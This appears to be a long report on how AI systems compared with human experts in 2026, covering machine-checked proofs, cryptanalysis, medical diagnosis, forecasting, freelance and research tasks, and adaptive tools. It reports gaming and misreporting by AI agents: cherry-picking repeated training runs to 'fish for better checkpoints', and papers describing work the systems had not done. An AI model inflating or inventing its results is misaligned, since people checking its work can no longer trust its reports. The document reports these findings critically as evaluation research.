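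One of OpenAI's October results had shown that the real parts all stay below some fixed number less than 1. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), that the October proof had mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with. The November proof looked completely different to him at first glance. It will take time to learn which of its ideas are new, because Alpöge published 17 million lines of computer code instead of an ordinary paper.

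### What the Lean checker guarantees

The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check them. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, so someone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust Claude, Alpöge or the 17 million lines.

People do have to check that the code proves the right statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that volunteers used two comparison tools to confirm that the theorem matched the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. They also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that several independent checkers accepted the proof, including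 two whose own reliability has been formally proved. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result within a day.

Such a certificate applies to the theorem but not to any accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with an example from school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it quietly corrected the error and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

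Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean code needs five, because the two use different arguments. The researchers claim only that the Lean code can't confirm that the paper is correct, not that the paper is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

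According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, the Lean proof establishes that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, but by a different route from the main paper. It does not cover other results in the six papers, such as the existence of infinitely many different exotic spheres, so people still have to check those.

A certificate also doesn't help anyone understand the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in his proof. Understanding matters because mathematicians want a proof partly for methods they can use elsewhere. *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (Hindustan Times) reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine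 the purpose of the subject.

### Codes that survived human review

Cryptographers build trust in a code by letting other people try to break it. HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the project.

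The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and doubling the key size would have restored their security, but it would also have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, though Qtonic Quantum, a security company, points out that Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

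Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and that Claude had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else. The result still counts as superhuman under this report's definition if the best specialists had tried hard to break HAWK, but if only a few people had studied the scheme closely, breaking it would be a lower bar than resolving the Riemann hypothesis.

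The HAWK attack was also easy to check, because anyone could run it against a weakened version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the key. Claude's other result that week, a faster attack on a simplified form of the widely used AES cipher, was still far too slow to run. Claude took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

In November Anthropic published four more papers, on lattice problems. These problems concern grids of points in many dimensions and underlie two new American encryption standards. An internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods on large enough versions of some of these problems. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that, at the sizes the standards use, the new method would take far more computing than the best known attacks, which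 are already impractical.

An invented example shows how a method can be faster in theory but slower in practice. Suppose an old method takes 2^(n/8) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,024, the old method takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The new method is faster only when n exceeds about 25,000. The gap for the real algorithm is so wide that the quantum computer needed to run it would require more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to researchers who spoke to NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The discovery surprised specialists as a theoretical result, but it doesn't make anyone's encryption less safe today.

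### Proofs about software

Programmers usually test software on a sample of inputs, which can miss inputs that cause failures. *Formal verification* proves that a property holds for every input covered by the theorem. It has always been slow. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, for example.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude, working with a partner company, Theorem, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs that would have made the property false. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. These proofs do not cover larger inputs,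 multithreaded programs, or mistakes unrelated to memory. Readers therefore need to check exactly what each theorem covers, much as they need to check the conditions in which a robot is designed to operate.

The same skills help attackers, although progress has been uneven. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Calling the model "superhuman at hacking" would blur these two abilities, which call for different defences.

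### Hard cases for "superhuman"

"Levels of AGI" rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman. Its most important competitor is laboratory experiment, which is how biologists normally determine a protein's shape. An experiment, such as passing X-rays through crystals of the protein, can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. It beat even the teams with specialists guiding the software, so it is fair to call it superhuman at prediction.

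"Superhuman" doesn't describe how AlphaFold compares with laboratory experiments, which supplied the answers that judges used to score the contest. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) checked AlphaFold's most confident predictions against experimental data and found substantial errors in about a tenth of them. AlphaFold is much faster and cheaper than an experiment, but less reliable.

A chess engine meets the definition, since the task is fixed and no grandmaster can beat a leading engine under normal conditions. But an engine can find the best move without being able to teach a beginner why it is best. Superhuman skill can also have gaps within a single game. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat the superhuman program KataGo in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that another program had discovered. KataGo would have beaten most top professionals in a normal match, but its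 strength against ordinary play was little indication of how it would do against an opponent looking for a specific weakness.

It can be unclear how much credit an AI deserves for a proof made with a human partner. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Together they did what no specialist had managed alone, but Claude might not have chosen that approach without him. The October results are better evidence about AI working alone, because OpenAI mostly gave its model the problem and a standard prompt.

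Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with colleagues months earlier. If the draft is correct, at least one person could solve the problem too, and Claude's advantage would be speed and having a proof ready to check. The hundreds of other solved problems would still be hard to explain without superhuman skill at proving theorems.

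But proving a stated theorem is only part of a mathematician's work. In August 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra was not yet building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. Neither task can be checked automatically. Judging by the record so far, AI is superhuman at proving or disproving many statements that people have already written down.

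### Why general models came first

Many people expected specialised systems to reach superhuman level first. AlphaZero was built for board games and AlphaFold for proteins. In 2024 DeepMind used systems designed for mathematics to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2025 OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard with general language models. One commenter in the forum discussion *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* found OpenAI's repeated emphasis on generality suspicious.

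Since then, general models have produced most of the best-known results. The HAWK attack came from a model that also writes ordinary software. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, which it was preparing as its next major product. Willison (2026) notes that each result cost less than $2,000 at an earlier model's prices, but that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve.

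Breadth probably helps because research problems span more than one subject. To attack HAWK, Claude reviewed the literature, reasoned about the mathematics, ran experiments and wrote a program to test the result. A system limited to a fixed set of proof steps could have done only part of this. General models also start with knowledge of much of what people have written about a problem, whereas AlphaZero had to discover chess openings for itself.

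Specialised systems still produce new results. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine Erdős problems in May 2026, writing all its proofs in Lean (Aaronson, 2026). Calling the strongest models "general" may also overstate their breadth, since OpenAI has not disclosed what extra mathematical training the model behind the October results received. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics could still struggle to plan a wedding.

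## Expert work where answers must be judged

People have to decide what counts as a good diagnosis, forecast or architect's floor plan, because no program can verify these the way a proof checker verifies a theorem. Their choices can favour either the AI or the human experts it is compared with.

Testers sometimes learn the right answer late or never. If a patient recovers within a week, for example, there may be no evidence of what was wrong. Human graders disagree, and AI graders can score AI work far too generously. Testers can avoid the wait by using old cases with known answers, but published cases are more unusual than everyday ones, and a language model may have been trained on them. Testers also have to set rules for the doctors they compare with the AI, who might find the published answer if allowed to search the web but would never accept working without it in a clinic.

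### Diagnosing published cases

Microsoft's best-known medical result depends heavily on how the test was designed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a game. The player reads two or three sentences about a patient, then can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the software adds up the cost of the tests.

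Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the possible diseases, one chooses tests to tell them apart, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and got the diagnosis right for $795.

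MAI-DxO, running on o3, correctly diagnosed 80% of the cases at about $2,400 each, and 85.5% when it could spend about three times as much. Twenty-one British and American doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, correctly diagnosed an average of 20% at $2,963 per case, and the best reached 41%.

The doctors were not allowed search engines, language models or any other online medical source. The cases are online, so the ban stopped them from looking up the answers. But the study had no group of doctors with tools, so it can't show how much of the 60-point gap came from the ban. An earlier Google study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025), allows a rough estimate. Doctors in that study received complete cases from the same journal series and listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each. They included the right one about a third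 of the time unaided and 44% of the time with search and standard references. Google's model alone included it 59% of the time. If tools also added ten points in Microsoft's study, the gap would still be about 50 points.

The choice of doctors may matter more. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. Doctors, usually working as a team, had eventually diagnosed every case the journal published, so an AI scored against those diagnoses can at best match that team. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or with a whole hospital.

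MAI-DxO therefore beat generalists working alone from memory, which is easier than beating the best specialists. The test included no patients who were healthy or had minor complaints, so it also couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold.

### Diagnosis in a working clinic

Google has tested a medical chatbot, AMIE, on real patients. For *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days before the visit, each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions, and AMIE suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A second doctor watched every chat by video link, ready to stop it. The clinic's doctor received the transcript before the appointment. Eight weeks later, three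 doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions used the medical records to work out what had been wrong with each patient.

Ninety-eight patients kept their appointments. AMIE's first diagnosis was right for 56% of them, its top three included the right one for 75%, and its top seven for 90%. Other doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinic's, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinic's plans as more practical and better value for money.

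It is hard to say whether this amounts to parity. AMIE was at a disadvantage because, unlike the clinic's doctors, it could not examine the patients. But the doctors had AMIE's list before they made their own, so they could borrow its ideas, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read it. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the answer used for marking was often just the clinic doctor's best judgement. AMIE scored somewhat higher on these patients, which may be partly because doctors adopted its suggestions.

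No supervisor had to stop a chat. By the 3/n rule used earlier for fatal crashes, zero stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stopped chats if every patient had used AMIE. Supervisors stepped in with a comment three times, once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and it had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether AMIE made anyone healthier.

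Besides diagnosing a disease, a doctor has to examine the patient, choose a treatment the patient can afford and will follow, and notice when it isn't working. AMIE's lower marks were for practicality and cost, which are part of choosing a treatment. Current models would probably diagnose better than MAI-DxO and AMIE, which both ran on models from 2025, but better diagnosis doesn't by itself make a treatment plan more practical.

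### Forecasting contests

Forecasts are easier to score than diagnoses because the event eventually happens or doesn't. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and programs. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These systems use general language models to read the news and estimate probabilities, and some have models from several companies debate the answer. Much of their advantage comes from how much research they can do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another.

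A stricter comparison produced no clear winner. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the professionals give an event 61%, the bots give it 50% and it happens, the professionals gain about 20 points. That was their average lead in the second quarter of 2025. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving 50.1% instead of 50%.

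Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a lead of about 6 points for the bots to a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals. This rules out a gap as wide as the one in 2025, but either side could still be moderately better. After a similar result in the spring, Metaculus warned against treating a statistically insignificant gap as a tie.

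The two contests can both be fair and still produce different results. The Cup ranks individuals, while Wilson's main result compares teams. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, which cancels out many individual mistakes. The contests also draw on different people, since anyone can enter the Cup but Metaculus selects its professionals for their track records. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

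The Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so whoever comes first among hundreds of entrants has probably been lucky as well as skilful. Entrants can also revise their forecasts while a question is open, which suits a program that can check the news all day. The Cup shows that an AI can win an open tournament, but Wilson's test is better evidence of how AI compares with the best people.

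### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

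Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to the design in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The piece points out that the superforecasters took part only once, in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the two sets of scores have to be compared using a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or finance, where having the data matters more than judgement. One system may also come out ahead by chance because so many are entered.

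After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts to the news. It also said that language models had not matched superforecasters in Good Judgment's own client work, though it acknowledged that the sample was small.

*The copier line* offers some support for the complaint about markets. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A program could do well on these questions largely by copying the price. Results with real money suggest that some systems can do more than copy. The Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch made 6% in about three months on $100,000 by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this was the sixth-best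 return in the betting exchange's history, and people rarely hear about the bots that lost.

The objection about the 2024 baseline is a good one, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's test, because professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same season. But those questions all resolve within months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

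Decision-makers also often want conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that specialists think AI is still behind the top superforecasters.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can finish a paid job. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it from real freelance projects in fields such as 3D design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects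 on which the AI's work is at least as good.

The best system managed 2.5% of the 240 projects, or six, in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

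A score of 41.3% is more than halfway to matching people, because parity is roughly 50%. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, evaluators would prefer the second version about as often as the first. Counting ties as successes would put the second freelancer's score a little over 50%.

However, freelancers can usually fix work that falls slightly short after a client comments on it, while some AI failures are much worse. When asked to redesign a bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5 did better on an engagement ring design, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. The models tested by July also failed at other jobs, including transcribing music and playtesting a real-time video game.

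The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project increased. A model might take minutes to do coding or digital art that would take a professional a few hours, but it could not do some short jobs. The length of a job is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do this kind of work.

Grading is a problem too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average score matched that of human evaluators on older models. It scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.25%. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch the fake bathroom picture, and AI judges are bad at using 3D software for the same reasons that AI workers are. The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it can help track progress, but it can't establish how good a model is.

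AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a person's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, well above the score for parity. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

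The kind of work probably explains most of that difference. Most GDPval tasks require a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, and the instructions contain nearly everything the worker needs. The freelance projects often require specialised software and a finished product that looks or sounds right. A model can write a well-specified report better than most professionals and still be unable to produce an acceptable animation.

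### Inventing a training method

Scientific research is even harder to judge, because the value of a new idea may not be clear for years. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, avoided some of this difficulty by asking AI agents to solve a problem that people had recently solved, which was to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. They compared the agents' results with a human-designed method in which the model learns from its own previous mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing that method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

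GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for the training time it added, or 35% on a more generous assessment. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method, even though it was probably in their training data.

Both agents' reports made their results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept good results that were due to chance. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If random variation follows a normal distribution, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, so a worthless method can look useful to a reader who sees only the best run. People therefore had to check everything, which removes some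 of the benefit of handing the work over.

This test covered one problem and compared the agents with a single recent paper that had succeeded, not with a researcher's typical week of work. But other tests have found similar weaknesses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with easily verified answers are too narrow to show whether AI can do research, and presents two broader case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's human authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

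### Novelty, honesty and credit

In a much larger experiment, 936 AI agents each produced a study over 12 weeks, within broad themes that people had chosen. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that the agents' papers scored higher than recent human ones for rigour and clarity in a blind comparison. But only 20% introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. The rigour scores may be too high, because reviewers who saw only the text missed errors that were found when someone ran the code.

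Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. Of these papers, 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because they described work the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra, which was both the judge and a competitor, had the best record, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time, so its lead over the other systems is uncertain.

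AI does much better on individual research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 35% at launching them. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human participant, but the testers had already chosen the problem.

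Researchers can dispute credit for a discovery even when the discovery is real. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it essentially the same as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, which had shared that work with Claude.

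Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026). If both accounts are accurate, two groups found the same thing independently. The agents would then deserve credit for a very fast search, but not for finding something that specialists could not. Nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did.

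### Which fields qualify as superhuman

AI is not yet superhuman at any of this work, since that would require beating the best specialists. It comes closest in forecasting, where it roughly matches professionals on questions that settle within a few months. In medicine, AI is much better than generalists working from memory at diagnosing difficult published cases, and about as good as clinic doctors at suggesting what might be wrong. But nobody has shown that it can take over a patient's care. It does self-contained office tasks better than many professionals, but even the best model is still somewhat worse than professionals at complete freelance projects. In research, AI can do many of the steps, but people still supply most of the new ideas and have to check the results.

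Some of these judgements may reflect a shortage of tests more than the models' lack of ability. A convincing test of diagnosis would compare a current model with leading specialists on new cases, giving the specialists their usual tools and enough time. If the model did better, that would be much stronger evidence of superhuman diagnosis than outperforming generalists who couldn't look anything up.

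## Tools that adapt to the person they assist

In learning, physical rehabilitation and much ordinary work, people have to keep doing the task themselves, so designers must decide how much help to give and when. An *adaptive assistance tool* sets both by measuring the person it is helping.

An adaptive tool works in a loop. It measures something about the user, such as answers, joint angles or steering, and uses the measurements to estimate a *hidden state*, something it can't observe directly, such as skill, intention or fatigue. It adjusts its help to fit the estimate, then measures again. For example, a car that monitors the driver for drowsiness might record how often the driver drifts within the lane and how long each blink lasts, estimate how sleepy the driver is, and warn a sleepy driver earlier.

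Fixed automation does not adjust to the person using it. Ordinary cruise control holds the chosen speed however tired the driver is, and "adaptive" cruise control adapts to the car in front, not to the driver. A spelling checker that lists five corrections offers options without adapting, since it gives a professor and a child the same list and changes nothing if they ignore it. A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary just qualifies as an adaptive tool.

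### Estimating what a pupil knows

The classic version of this loop for tutoring is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s. It treats a skill, such as adding fractions, as either mastered or not. The program can't measure mastery directly, so it keeps a probability of mastery, L, and updates it after every answer.

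A correct answer isn't proof of mastery, because a pupil may guess. A wrong answer isn't proof of ignorance, because a pupil who knows the method may slip. If g is the chance of a lucky guess and s is the chance of a slip, the probability of mastery after a correct answer is

L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

Suppose L is 0.40, g is 0.20 and s is 0.10. The chance that the pupil has mastered the skill and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The chance that the pupil hasn't mastered it and guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. After a correct answer, the new estimate of L is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75.

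The pupil may also have learned something from the exercise, so with a learning rate of 0.15, the program adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to about 0.79. A second correct answer raises it just past 0.95, a common threshold for moving on to the next skill. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to about 0.22, and the program would have set more practice.

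These numbers depend on the assumed rates. If pupils guess correctly 40% of the time, the first correct answer justifies an estimate of only 0.60 before allowing for any learning, and a program that assumes 20% will move them on too soon. The method also treats all wrong answers alike. A pupil who says that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖ has probably added the numerators and denominators separately, which is a different problem from a careless slip.

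### Language-model tutors and memory

A tutor that runs on a language model can recognise the mistake behind ⅖ and ask about it. It usually keeps no explicit probability of mastery, and its assessment of the pupil depends on the conversation so far, which makes that assessment richer but much harder to inspect.

It also loses that view when the conversation ends, unless the assistant has a memory. An assistant with a memory saves notes about a user and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. This extends the loop over weeks or months, but notes can become outdated. A September note that a student "struggles with fractions" may still be making the exercises too easy in December, whereas knowledge tracing revises its estimate after each answer.

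A worse failure is adapting to a label instead of a measurement. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mei Tan and Lena Phalen of Stanford had four language models comment on 600 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds, with descriptions of the writers attached at random. The same essay might get advice about counterarguments if its writer was described as high-achieving, and spelling corrections if the writer was described as struggling. Yet the essay was the only real evidence of how well the pupil wrote. The experiment used old models, such as GPT-4o, so current systems may do better.

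### Exoskeletons that tune themselves

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that adds force to the wearer's joints. At the ankle, a motor helps the calf push off the ground. A push that comes too early works against the wearer. Engineers describe each push by a curve with a few adjustable numbers, such as the peak force and its timing. The best curve differs between people.

Researchers used to find the best exoskeleton settings for each wearer by measuring the wearer's breath to work out how much energy the body was using. That takes minutes for each setting and requires a mask and a treadmill. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade and colleagues (2022) replaced the mask with cheap sensors on the boot. They trained a model on earlier laboratory data to predict from ankle movement which of two settings would use less energy. The software then tried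 a batch of settings, used the better ones to choose the next batch, and repeated the process. After about an hour of tuning, people walked 9% faster outdoors than in ordinary shoes and used 17% less energy to cover the same distance.

Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, eliminated the hour of tuning. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning on a simulated person wearing a simulated hip exoskeleton, then tested it on real people. It cut their energy use by 24% in walking, 13% in running and 15% in climbing stairs. The controller responds to the wearer's movements many times a second, but unlike Slade's, it doesn't also search for the settings that suit that person's body.

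Developers have traditionally had to record people wearing each new exoskeleton. In 2025 Scherpereel and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported avoiding most of this work by training a network to convert existing recordings of people moving without a device into the readings the device's sensors would have produced. If this works for many designs, it will remove one of the main tasks in building a new exoskeleton.

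The experiments by Slade and Luo involved small groups of healthy adults. People recovering from a stroke stand to gain more, but their walking differs from the typical pattern and varies from person to person, so a controller trained on a standard simulated body is least likely to work for them without changes.

### Sharing control with a machine

A person with limited movement may steer a robot arm with a joystick, or with a sensor that picks up brain activity. These commands are slow and noisy. In *shared control*, software guesses what the person is trying to reach and blends its own command with theirs:

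u = (1 − α)u_user + αu_machine

Here u is the movement the arm makes, and α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share.

Suppose a cup on the left and a cup on the right are equally likely to be the user's goal, and the user nudges the joystick left. If people make that nudge 80% of the time when they want the left cup and 30% of the time when they want the right one, the probability of the left cup rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30), or about 73%. A second left nudge raises it to about 88%. Many designs increase α, the weight given to the machine's command, as this probability rises. With α at 0.5, if the user aims 20 degrees off and the machine aims straight at the cup, the resulting movement is about 10 degrees off.

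The danger is a confident wrong guess. If the user pushes right and the machine pushes left equally hard, the arm moves right only while α, the machine's share of control, is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the user can't override the machine by pushing. Designers often cap α, or lower it when the user's commands keep conflicting with the guess.

Brain–computer interfaces gain most from this help because their signals are so poor. Lee and colleagues tested it at the University of California, Los Angeles, with four people, one of them paralysed (*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, 2025). All wore electrode caps, which recorded brain activity without surgery. In one task, they moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there. With an AI copilot that inferred the intended target, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the unaided rate. In another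 task, participants directed a robot arm to move four blocks to chosen places, with a copilot that used a camera to find the blocks. The paralysed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not do the task without it.

A copilot that picked a target at random would be right only one time in eight, so the user's signals clearly mattered. But the copilot had only eight targets to choose from. A kitchen contains hundreds of things a person might want to pick up, and guessing among them from the same weak signal would be much harder. The experiment also included only one paralysed participant, so it can't show how much a typical patient would benefit.

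### Three trials of AI tutors that disagree

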